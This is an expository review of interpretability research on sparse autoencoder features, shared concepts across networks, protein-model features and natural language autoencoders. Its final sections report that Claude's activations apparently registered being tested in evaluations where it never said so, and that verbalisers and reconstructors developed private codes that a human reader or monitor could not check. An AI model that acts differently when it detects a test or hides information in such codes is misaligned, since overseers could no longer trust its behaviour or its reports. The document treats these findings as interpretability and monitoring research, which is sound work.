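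The features also failed to preserve most relations between concepts. Every word that begins with "wa" also begins with "w", so the tokens that activate the feature for "wa" should be a subset of those that activate the feature for "w". The features preserved this nesting in 0.8% of 58,104 such pairs. In 39% of the pairs, both concepts had the same feature. The tokens that activated the feature for "tw" were usually a subset of those for "w" instead of those for "t".

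Spelling is a harsh test because a language model receives whole tokens and has to learn indirectly which letters they contain, so it may have no precise concept of "begins with b". The 5% figure also depends on the rule for choosing features. But features for weekdays often fell outside the feature for "time" as well. The features did have their own hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues paired each feature with a reasonably specific one that covered most of its tokens, and 70% of the pairs made sense as a category and a broader category, such as Reuters and CNN under news media. Many-to-many matching is probably normal for current SAEs, but these results don't show how much of it would remain with a tool that handled curves and hierarchies properly.

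### Whether the model needs the feature

A feature can match a concept and still make little difference to the output. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on features for single words, where the concept is hardly in doubt. They removed each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's score for its word. As a control, they removed other features of similar strength. Removing the word features lowered the score significantly more than removing the control features in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model.

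Most of the features are therefore needed, though often only slightly. For one set of dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, removing a feature lowered the final score by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. A drop of 0.26 reduces a word's odds against any other word by about 23%. Removing a feature from an early layer had little effect on the final score but disturbed more of the layers that followed.

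Cho and colleagues also read off a prediction at the layer where they had removed the feature and checked whether the word kept roughly the same rank. It did for 96% to 98% of features with the LlamaScope dictionaries, made for two 8-billion-parameter models, and for 62% to 71% with the GemmaScope dictionaries, made for two Gemma 2 models. Both the model and the dictionary differ here, so either could be responsible for the gap. Gemma 3 1B has dictionaries from two sources, which allows a comparison within one model. The word kept its rank for 91% of the features from one source and 68% from the other. A feature may therefore seem dispensable only because other features in the dictionary carry the same information. Researchers would have to remove all of these features together before concluding that a model doesn't use a concept.

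### How features get their labels

Nobody can read millions of features, so language models write most of the labels. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) print the instructions they used to label 36,864 features. They collected the 16 passages that activated each feature most strongly, marked the tokens where it was active, and asked GPT-5 mini for a short description beginning "This neuron captures...". A model given such a request will nearly always produce a description. For example, one label describes file extensions, the M in "M.V.P.", and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal" as short identifier-like tokens. Marcílio-Jr and Eler report no test of the labels.

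Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, allowed the labelling model to reject a feature if the ten sentences that activated it most strongly had nothing in common. The model still labelled one feature "Rosetta & Rose Entities", because the feature responds to a translation program called Rosetta and a school called Rosemont, whose names share a string of letters. Another feature responds to "Ajax" whether the word refers to a football club, a ship or a Greek hero.

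To score a label, researchers give it to a language model along with new texts and ask which of them activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose used 100 texts that did and 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. A label can score well and still be a bad description, because features are rarely active in ordinary text. Suppose the scorer accepts 90 of the 100 active texts and wrongly accepts 10 of the 100 inactive ones, for a score of 0.9. If the feature is active in one text in 1,000, then among 100,000 ordinary texts the label will fit 90 of the 100 active ones and 9,990 of the others. Fewer than 1% of the texts that fit the label activate the feature. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' best description of the feature for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

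A feature can also have an accurate label without reappearing in another dictionary. One of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a score of 0.87, but its counterpart in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs can yield plausible labels even for a transformer with random, untrained weights. Different words still produce different activations in such a network, so an SAE can find patterns that come from the text. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the concept, unless the feature also does better than features from an untrained network.

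### The case for features

Despite these faults, some features behave much as concepts should. A person's concept of home doesn't depend on the language they read about it in, and Zhang and colleagues found features that respond to "home", Spanish "hogar" and Norwegian "hjem". Brinkmann and colleagues found features for number, gender and tense that also worked across languages, and changing them altered the words that a model produced in translation. Similar spelling or a label writer's imagination would not easily explain these results.

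Features can also steer behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude talked about nothing else and even claimed to be the bridge. Grindrod points out that the feature would never normally reach that strength, and that such steering often makes a model write nonsense. In a less drastic example, Shin and Kim used a search system to find sentences similar to "The updated safety guidelines applied only to heavy machinery operators" and then set a feature for industrial safety to 0. The top result fell to ninth place, and sentences about changes in regulations moved up. This fits the feature's label, but it is a single illustration, not a measured success rate.

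Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After a little further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and contained few unstable features. So, at least for this model, good reconstruction doesn't require features that depend on chance. But greater consistency doesn't guarantee a better match with human concepts, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

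### Is meaning built from parts?

If words' representations consist of features, perhaps their meanings consist of simpler meanings. The meaning of "king" might combine male, royal and leader, each to some degree. Grindrod calls this the feature composition view and contrasts it with holism, the view that a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words. In earlier work with colleagues, Grindrod argued that language models suggest holism. They place words with similar meanings close together, and two models with different dimensions can capture the same meanings if each word has the same neighbours in both.

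The simplest argument for composition is that an SAE rebuilds a word's activations by adding up features, so the features must be the parts. Grindrod answers with an analogy. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten columns, many columns would be interchangeable and a limited stock of them could rebuild all the words, but no column would be part of a word's meaning. The analogy works against the argument from reconstruction but less well against the evidence from steering, because swapping columns wouldn't change a text's subject in a predictable way. A feature that can change the subject predictably has more to do with meaning than a column of paper has, although it could cause the model to write about a subject without being a component of any word's meaning.

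Grindrod then looks at actual features. In *Moby Dick*, the narrator finds himself "growing grim about the mouth", and in Bricken and colleagues' small model, four features contribute noticeably to the representation of "growing":

- one for forms of "grow", at 45% of its maximum strength
- one for words in which "me" or "myself" is likely to follow, at 15%
- one for words ending in "-ing", at 12%
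- one for verbs connected with the body, at 8%

These describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but they don't define growing. The feature for "grow" carries nearly all of the meaning, and none of the others breaks it down further. Other features are highly specific, such as one for air conditioning systems, and a dictionary with millions of features has far more entries than a language model has tokens. Grindrod concludes that features are further meaningful items alongside words, with similarities of their own, rather than the basic parts of meanings, so holists can add them to their network.

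Much of this evidence is about SAEs, not the models they are used to study. Absorption and merged features show that an SAE's features aren't basic, but a model could still build its representations from parts that SAEs fail to isolate. The most convincing candidates for such parts are grammatical, such as the plural features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found to affect the choice of verb. Each is active for many nouns, as a reusable part should be. "Growing" divides in the same way, into "grow" and "-ing". The stem remains whole, which fits neither view neatly. An undivided stem is closer to Jerry Fodor's atomism, which holds that most word meanings have no parts and don't depend on other words.

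Fodor also objected to dividing concepts into parts, and his objection applies here. If "red" consists of "coloured" and something else, the something else must already pick out red things, which are all coloured anyway, so the part "coloured" adds nothing. Grindrod adds that features come in degrees, and that it is unclear what a king with half the "royal" feature would be. A model can always compute such a vector, but whether it means anything depends on what the model does with it, which an experimenter can at least check.

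Similarity between words isn't evidence for holism over composition, because both predict it. Suppose "king" is the sum of directions for royal and male, "queen" of royal and female, and "brother" of male and sibling, where all the directions are perpendicular and of equal length. The cosine is 0.5 between "king" and "queen" and between "king" and "brother", which share a part, and 0 between "queen" and "brother", which don't. A holist has to claim that the relations between words come first and the parts are only a way of describing them, but the distances between words can't show whether that is true. Grindrod also accepts that holism and composition are compatible if every word bears some relation to every basic meaning.

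Grindrod's version of holism requires features to be countable. Features are directions in a continuous space, so there is always another between any two. If all of these had meanings, no network of separate nodes could include them. Grindrod replies that nobody expects to find a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, and allows exceptions for words like "tall". Bhalla and colleagues' curves suggest that the exceptions are common. There are other temperatures between the points for 20 and 30 degrees, and people can distinguish colours between red and orange even when they have no word for them. But holism could probably do without the requirement, since distances between points on a curve are as well defined as links in a network.

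## Could a network have concepts that people lack?

Lacking a concept can mean having no name for it, needing effort to learn it, or being unable to grasp it. A feature that nobody can label may stand for something familiar that people have never needed to name, such as a colour between red and orange.

### Unnamed, learnable and ungraspable concepts

Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue, while English speakers can call both "blue". *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish having a word for a concept from having a representation of it. An English speaker who hears about the distinction can sort most paint samples into two piles straight away. A concept is merely unnamed if a short description in existing words lets people sort new cases.

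Other concepts take practice to learn. Spin, in quantum physics, has no everyday counterpart. An electron has to turn through 720 degrees, instead of 360, before its state is the same again. A definition in ordinary words conveys little of this, but students learn to reason with spin by doing calculations. An experimenter could find out whether people can learn a network's concept by training them on examples and then testing them on new ones. The chess concepts that grandmasters studied in AlphaZero's games may be learnable this way.

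The linguist Noam Chomsky has often used rats to illustrate concepts that a mind can't grasp. Rats can learn many mazes, but not one in which the correct path turns right at every prime-numbered junction. There may also be concepts that people can't grasp. This is hard to test, because people who fail to learn something might still learn it from a better teacher.

"Ungraspable" is hard to define. Anyone with a network's weights and enough time could calculate by hand how far its activations lie along any direction, and so apply any distinction the network makes. But they might not understand the distinction, just as someone can follow a recipe to check whether a number is prime without understanding what a prime is. An ungraspable concept therefore has to mean one that nobody could use in their own thinking, even if they could calculate where it applies.

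### Why concepts might be shared

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis in 2021. We can predict how hard the gas in a cylinder will push on a piston from the gas's temperature, volume and amount, without knowing the positions of its molecules, which collisions soon scramble. Wentworth conjectured that most of the world can be summarized in this way, that everyday human concepts are largely such summaries, and that very different learning systems would arrive at the same ones. If so, networks should share most of their concepts with people.

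However, which summary is useful depends on what a system has to predict and what information it has. For example, whether Liu and colleagues' transformers better encoded the shape of a planet's orbit or the force behind it depended on how many past positions they were given. People know both concepts, but the world alone didn't determine which one a network learned.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this comparison, pictures and texts are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to recover the reality behind them.

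Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation if there is one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world of separate events, in which every sensor gives each event its own unmistakable reading. The proof uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two events occur together than chance would predict:

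PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) )

If rain and umbrellas each occur 10% of the time and occur together 5% of the time, that is five times as often as if they were independent (0.05/0.01). The natural logarithm of this ratio, about 1.6, is their pointwise mutual information (PMI), and it is the same whether one counts pictures or words. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. Under some further conditions, it does this best when the dot product of two observations' vectors equals their PMI plus a constant. A network trained on pictures and one trained on words would therefore learn the same similarities.

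Real sensors aren't like this. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and no photograph can express a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that more detailed captions increased the agreement between language and vision models.

### Comparing neighbours

To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues gave photographs from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. For each photograph, they found the k other photographs with the most similar vectors, and they did the same for its caption. They then calculated what share of the two lists matched. For example, if k is 3, the photographs nearest to one of a dog might show a wolf, a cat and a sheep, while the nearest captions describe a cat, a wolf and a bone. The share is then two thirds. The score is the average share over all the pairs of photographs and captions.

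Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, which means the models shared, on average, fewer than two of each item's ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01 with 1,024 pairs, so the agreement is real, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap from a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that such comparisons can unfairly favour large models. Some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items, not only neighbours. With a limited number of examples, CKA gives even unrelated vectors a positive score, which rises with the number of entries in each vector. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other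 and report the best match. Deeper models have more layers to compare, and so more chances of a high score by luck.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their photographs, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the choice of the best layers. This gave a threshold t that unrelated data seldom exceed. They then rescaled the real score s:

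calibrated score = (s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t

Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.36 with a threshold of 0.28. Their calibrated scores are 0.125 and 0.11, so the large model no longer scores higher.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the measure based on neighbours it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models better on which items are close to each other, but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

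They describe this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, which seems right, because Huh and colleagues' main evidence was already about neighbours. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues had themselves seen only a very weak trend with CKA. The neighbour result survives the re-analysis, but the case that networks are approaching one common map is weaker.

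Bangachev and colleagues also suggest why two networks can agree about which things are neighbours but not about the distances between them. In their model, each thing has a few attributes, and two things are similar if they share attributes that the network weights heavily. Suppose a dog and a cat share "animal" and "pet", a dog and a wolf share only "animal", and a dog and a car share neither. Similarity is the sum of the squared weights of the shared attributes. If one network gives both attributes a weight of 1, the dog's similarities to the cat, wolf and car are 2, 1 and 0. If another gives "animal" a weight of 1 and "pet" a weight of 3, they are 10, 1 and 0. The cat is still nearest to the dog and the car farthest, but the distances are very different.

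In support of this, Bangachev and colleagues found that SAE features typically agreed more closely across models than the original activations did. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more about common words than about rare ones, as we would expect if scarce data make representations noisy.

### Agreement with people

Networks could resemble one another and still differ from people. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that similarity between structures doesn't show what they represent. It argues that the evidence fits the weaker claim that large datasets lead models to similar useful structures. Pierucci and colleagues add that two networks could converge on a distinction that no human description captures. Huh and colleagues themselves suspect that some of the convergence reflects developers' preference for human-like systems, and that specialised networks may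 not converge.

Image classifiers often give the wrong answer after changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice, and the same changes often cause errors in several networks. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made such changes to photographs so that a network classified a dog, for instance, as a cat. They labelled each altered photograph with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on these examples. The training set looks mislabelled to a person, yet the new network classified unaltered photographs much better than chance. The tiny patterns therefore carry information about what is in a picture.

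This is good evidence that networks can share a distinction that people don't make. But people miss it because their eyes don't pick up the patterns, much as they miss the ultraviolet markings on flowers that bees can see. People discovered ultraviolet light with instruments and now understand it well. The patterns in photographs have no names so far, but nothing in the experiment suggests that people couldn't understand them.

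Networks and people do agree on other concepts. Huh and colleagues reproduced a finding by Abdou and colleagues that language models arrange colours much as human perception does. They also got a similar arrangement by counting which colours occur near each other in photographs. Colour is an easy case because it varies along only a few dimensions. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a broader test. If brains share the supposed common representation, models should resemble brains more as they grow and improve. Even then, some individual features could have no human counterpart.

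### The argument from counting

Pierucci and colleagues call a distinction that a model represents and uses, and for which people have no adequate concept, a xeno-representation. They first argue that a network has far more possible distinctions than people could describe:

1. At any point in its computation, a network's state is a list of numbers. If the numbers can take any value in a continuous range, there are infinitely many states.
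2. A property of states is any set of them. "The activations lie more than 2 along the direction for French" picks out one such set, and so does any arbitrary selection.
3. A description is a finite string of symbols from an alphabet that is itself finite or countable. All such strings can go into one numbered list, so there are only countably many.
4. Each description picks out at most one property, so people can describe only countably many properties.
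5. An infinite set has uncountably many subsets, as Georg Cantor proved.
6. Therefore some properties have no finite description.

Cantor's reasoning shows how a property can be missing from the list. We can number the describable properties P1, P2, P3 and so on, and pair each with a different state, z1, z2, z3 and so on. We then form a set that includes z1 exactly when P1 doesn't, z2 exactly when P2 doesn't, and so on. This set differs from every describable property in at least one state, so it is a property that isn't on the list.

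The argument is valid, but it applies to every continuous system. The temperatures at different points in a cup of tea also have uncountably many possible properties, but this does not show that tea has concepts people lack. Pierucci and colleagues concede that most such properties are arbitrary and that only experiments can show which ones a trained model uses.

A real network has finitely many weights, each stored with a limited number of digits. The weights and the calculation therefore give a finite description of any feature the network computes. So no real network computes the properties that the argument proves indescribable.

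Pierucci and colleagues note that a real network has only finitely many states, and say that the problem then becomes the length of descriptions. With N states there are 2^N properties, and most have no short description. But this doesn't show much about networks' concepts, because a network couldn't compute most of these properties either. Ten activations with 256 possible values each have about 10²⁴ states, so specifying an arbitrary property of them takes about 10²⁴ bits, one for each state. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, at 16 bits each, take up less than 10¹³ bits, so almost none of these properties could be features of a model that size. Counting properties can't settle the question that matters, which is whether the features that networks do compute have descriptions short enough for people to think with.

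### Human labels find human concepts

Pierucci and colleagues have a stronger argument, which is that the familiar concepts in the literature are a biased sample because of how researchers search. Probes and Network Dissection can find only concepts that somebody has already labelled, and steering vectors usually start from a contrast that somebody chose. SAEs need neither labels nor a chosen contrast, but researchers tend to judge SAE features by whether someone can name them. Pierucci and colleagues compare the situation to Fermi's question about why nobody has seen aliens in such a large universe.

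Language models will label almost any SAE feature, so one for an unfamiliar concept would probably get a familiar but wrong name. This weakens the evidence that networks have only human concepts, but it isn't evidence that they have others.

To find a xeno-representation, Pierucci and colleagues would look for a structure that recurs across many inputs, changes the model's behaviour when a researcher intervenes on it, and has no stable interpretation. They distinguish designating a feature, for instance by giving its coordinates, from interpreting it, so a researcher could study a feature in detail before anyone knew what it meant.

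All their examples are hypothetical. One is a feature that makes distant words more likely to share a particular letter. They admit that a person could describe this feature completely, so it would only lack a name. Another feature responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected turn in a piece of music and a legal exception that changes how a rule applies. The phrase "a broken expectation" roughly covers these cases, and people might learn the exact distinction from enough examples. They also imagine the point halfway between a model's representations of love and of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Such a point always exists, but it may not represent anything in the model, just as the midpoint between two weekdays arranged on a circle corresponds to no day. They accept that the point matters only if the model uses it.

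The lack of a stable interpretation is by itself weak evidence that a feature represents a concept people lack, because faulty tools can also make features look strange. For example, absorption can produce a feature for women's names other than "Lily", even if the model represents women's names in the ordinary way. A candidate for a concept people lack should therefore also reappear in dictionaries built by different methods.

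### Could anyone recognise an untranslatable concept?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a conceptual scheme that can't be translated into ours makes no clear sense. He thought that if none of a creature's utterances can be translated, there is no reason to count them as a language. If only some can't be translated, the interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker shares most of our beliefs. Each remaining mismatch could then be a difference in concepts or in opinion. In his example, a companion sees a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a boat with its smaller mast further back. The companion may have misjudged the position of the mast or may use the word "yawl" differently. Davidson saw no general way to distinguish differences in concepts from differences in opinion, and so no clear case of a different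 scheme.

Researchers can change a feature in a network and measure the effect without translating anything, which gives them evidence that Davidson's interpreter didn't have. But his objection still has some force, because the effect only shows that the feature is part of a mechanism. By Harding's standard, a representation must also be able to be wrong, and it is hard to say when a feature is wrong without some idea of what it is supposed to represent.

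If only some of a network's concepts can't be translated into human terms, people may still be able to learn them. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn pointed out that people can learn a term without being able to translate it. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. No modern word can replace "phlogiston" throughout their writings, but a historian can learn to use it as they did. Similarly, a researcher who understands most of a network's features could use them to work out what an unfamiliar one contributes. The researcher might then learn the concept before having a word for it, and could invent one.

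This reply supports only the possibility of concepts that people lack but can learn. Thomas Nagel offered an analogy in 1986 for concepts that people could never grasp. People who never developed beyond the mental age of nine could not understand Gödel's theorem, but it would still be true and others could understand it. Similarly, there may be truths that adults cannot understand but some other kind of mind could. The analogy makes such concepts conceivable, but it isn't evidence that any existing network has them.

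### Features that biologists had not labelled

Most concepts that people look for in language models already have names. Protein models are a better place to look for new ones, because biologists know that their labels for proteins are incomplete. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids in the chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs with 10,240 features each on ESM-2, a small protein language model with six layers of 320 dimensions. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have labelled parts of proteins.

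Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched at least one concept with an F1 score above 0.5, compared with at most 46 of the model's own neurons. The concepts included binding sites and zinc fingers (small structures that hold a zinc atom). The matches depend on what the model had learned, because when Simon and Zou shuffled its weights and trained new SAEs, no features matched any of the more complex biological concepts, though hundreds responded to particular amino acids.

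The matches are looser than the F1 scores suggest, because a feature can match a label without covering everything the label describes. One feature responds to only two positions in a type of protein section that is hundreds of amino acids long, so its ordinary recall is 0.011. Simon and Zou instead counted a section as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised the recall to 1. This is reasonable for features that mark a specific spot.

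Some apparent errors were gaps in the labels. One feature marks a single amino acid in a pattern called the Nudix box. Only one of the proteins that strongly activated it lacked the Swiss-Prot label, and another database confirmed that this protein also has the pattern. The feature therefore matched a human concept more completely than the Swiss-Prot labels did. Another feature may mark where certain sugar-processing enzymes bind other molecules, but nobody had checked these sites in a laboratory when Simon and Zou reported them.

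Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features across the layers, but the others aren't necessarily new to biology. One responds to a spiral structure that biologists know but Swiss-Prot doesn't label. Simon and Zou also had Claude describe 1,200 features and predict from each description how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between the predicted and true values was 0.72. Claude had to predict only the strongest activation in each protein, not its position, so a vague description could still score well. The features with poor scores could be noise, familiar patterns with bad descriptions, or concepts that biologists don't yet have.

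To establish a new concept, biologists would have to show that the positions a feature marks share something besides activating it, such as a shape or a function. Aaron Klug and his colleagues did this without a network in 1985, when they noticed a pattern of about 30 amino acids that repeats along a frog protein and proposed that each repeat folds around a zinc atom. These repeats are the zinc fingers that ESM-2's features match.

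## Putting activations into words

A language model that labels features usually works from the passages that activate them, not from the activations themselves. Newer methods put the activations into words more directly. Their output is easy to read but hard to check, because nobody has a correct description of an activation to compare it with.

### From an activation to a text and back

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it to a more restricted form. In a sparse autoencoder, that form is a short list of dictionary entries. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used English text instead. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They call the model under study the target, and their method needs two additional copies of it.

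The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector. The program replaces the embedding of one token in the prompt with an activation vector from the target. The verbaliser then generates four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in all. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the text, and an affine map turns its activations at the last token into an estimate of the original vector.

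Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises many snippets of text. The verbaliser learns to write each summary from the target's activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
2. The two copies then train together without summaries. The verbaliser writes texts for an activation, the reconstructor turns them into vectors, and training makes the texts with the smallest errors more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to reduce its errors on these texts. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had after the first stage.

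The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). For an activation h and its reconstruction ĥ, it is

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The first stage usually reaches 0.3 to 0.4. By the end of the second stage, the autoencoders for three Claude models had reached 0.6 to 0.8.

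The reconstruction error does not measure whether the text is readable English. In some early runs without the first stage, the text turned into gibberish while the FVE went up. The summaries also shaped what the verbaliser writes about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude to imagine what a language model reading the snippet must be "thinking about", so the verbaliser first learned to describe a model's thoughts from Claude's guesses about them. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

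### True themes and invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the texts on cases where they knew something the activation should encode. Scores rose during the second stage, though sometimes only slightly, as from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The researchers note that a language model could probably do well on all these tests by reading the original input, so the tests are mainly useful for comparing one autoencoder with another.

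Editing the texts provides stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbaliser's text for the end of this line mentioned a rabbit as the likely rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, edited related words, and ran both versions of the text through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two resulting vectors to Claude's activations changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

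In another experiment, Claude gave even numbers when a user asked for odd ones, because its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the verbaliser's text and steering with the difference made odd answers more common. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't simply have promoted them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence of a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept only that the state influences the choice. The state could also be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, since steering would probably have the same effect in each case.

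The texts have also led to discoveries. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the verbaliser had described the user as a Russian speaker well before the answer began. This suggested that some training examples might pair prompts translated into English with untranslated answers. The researchers checked the data and found such examples.

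But the texts also contain many made-up claims. For a passage about Korean history, the verbaliser's text included the name of a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a passage's theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as reconstruction improved.

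For example, suppose that passages about two Korean kings have the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), and that the average activation over all passages is (0, 0). If a description mentions only Korean history and the reconstructor returns (10, 0), the squared error is 1, out of a total of 101. The description explains 99% of the variance without distinguishing the kings, and naming the wrong king would lower that figure only slightly.

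Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and confirming important findings by other methods. Their advice is sensible, but they give error rates only for claims about the input, which anyone can check. Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. For example, the verbaliser's texts suggested that Claude recognised a test in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these, Claude never mentioned being tested. Such texts became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic or steered Claude away from the idea of a test. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state encoding the artificial style of the prompts would have changed in the same way. The experiments make it likely that the activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, but they don't show that Claude believes it is being tested.

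### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld's main argument is that to reconstruct an activation from a text, the text has to identify the activation but doesn't have to describe it truly. People can also identify things with false descriptions. In an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan, someone at a party asks about "the man drinking a martini", and everyone knows who the speaker means, even though the man's glass contains only water.

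A false text can still allow perfect reconstruction, as XOR network A can show. Its hidden activations are (0, 0) when no input is on, (1, 0) when one is on and (2, 1) when both are. If a verbaliser writes "both inputs are on" for (1, 0) and "one input is on" for (2, 1), and the reconstructor learns to reverse the swap, reconstruction is perfect although both texts are false. The verbaliser could also add "and today is Tuesday" to every text. If the reconstructor ignores the addition, the error stays the same, so training does not favour removing it.

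So the reconstructor may depend on words in a sense that no reader would guess, or it may ignore words that a reader would take seriously. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by shuffling the passages in the verbaliser's texts, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the autoencoders don't rely on exact wording or order. But this doesn't rule out a code like the one in the XOR example, because "both inputs are on" keeps its swapped meaning in a paraphrase or in French. A second reconstructor not trained with this verbaliser would reveal the swap.

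Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used a second reconstructor in this way on small networks trained on artificial stories and market listings. The texts were generated from templates, so Dingeto knew exactly what each activation should describe. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, with false statements that the reconstruction depended on. With the second reconstructor, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True statements still affected it, so the fall wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor.

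Dingeto reports these codes only for the artificial data. In a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, the main problem was wording that had little effect on the reconstruction. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, to false alternatives, and only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. This is a lower bound because the method misses some claims that matter. Still, reconstruction worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mostly on the gist.

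*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar gap in one released autoencoder. The reconstructor had to pick out the text the verbaliser had written for an activation, and it did so in all 320 comparisons with texts about other activations. When the alternative was a copy of the right text with one claim changed to a false one, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this isn't clearly better than guessing. Denamganaï treated the verbaliser's texts as true, although they can contain errors, which may have lowered the score. The result still fits Šekrst and Geld's argument well, since the texts distinguished the activation from others every time but were of little use for telling true details from false ones.

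One remedy is to change the target model instead of the verbaliser. Dingeto trained small target models to keep certain facts readable by a linear probe, and new verbalisers then stated almost all these facts correctly. With Pythia-160M, a real language model, verbalisers stated them correctly less than half the time, but an independent probe could detect many of the false statements. This training works only for facts somebody has chosen in advance, whereas the original method is attractive because its output can include things nobody thought to ask about.

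### Does a verbaliser know more than a reader?

A verbaliser might also infer the input from the activations and comment on it, as any reader of the input could. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier verbalisation methods for this, using Llama 3. A second system rebuilt the input from the activations and answered questions using only the rebuilt text. It matched the verbaliser on half of the tasks in one collection, and the input partly explained the verbaliser's success on the other half. Natural language autoencoders also sometimes quote the input, so the same doubt applies to them.

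There is some evidence that they can do more. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined 12 fine-tuned models that hint at a secret word, such as "moon" or "snow", but never say it. The verbalisers had been trained only on the original models, yet they named the secret word at 14% to 27% of the positions. They can't have copied the word from the models' answers, though the hints may have helped them guess it.

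In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen read either the document itself or only a verbaliser's texts about four to eight of Qwen's activations from that document. It was more accurate with the verbaliser's texts for almost every wording of the question. The activations therefore seem to contain information that Qwen doesn't report when it reads the document, although the verbaliser, which is also a language model, may have inferred some of the answers itself. Mossing also worked on the original method, so this isn't an independent check.

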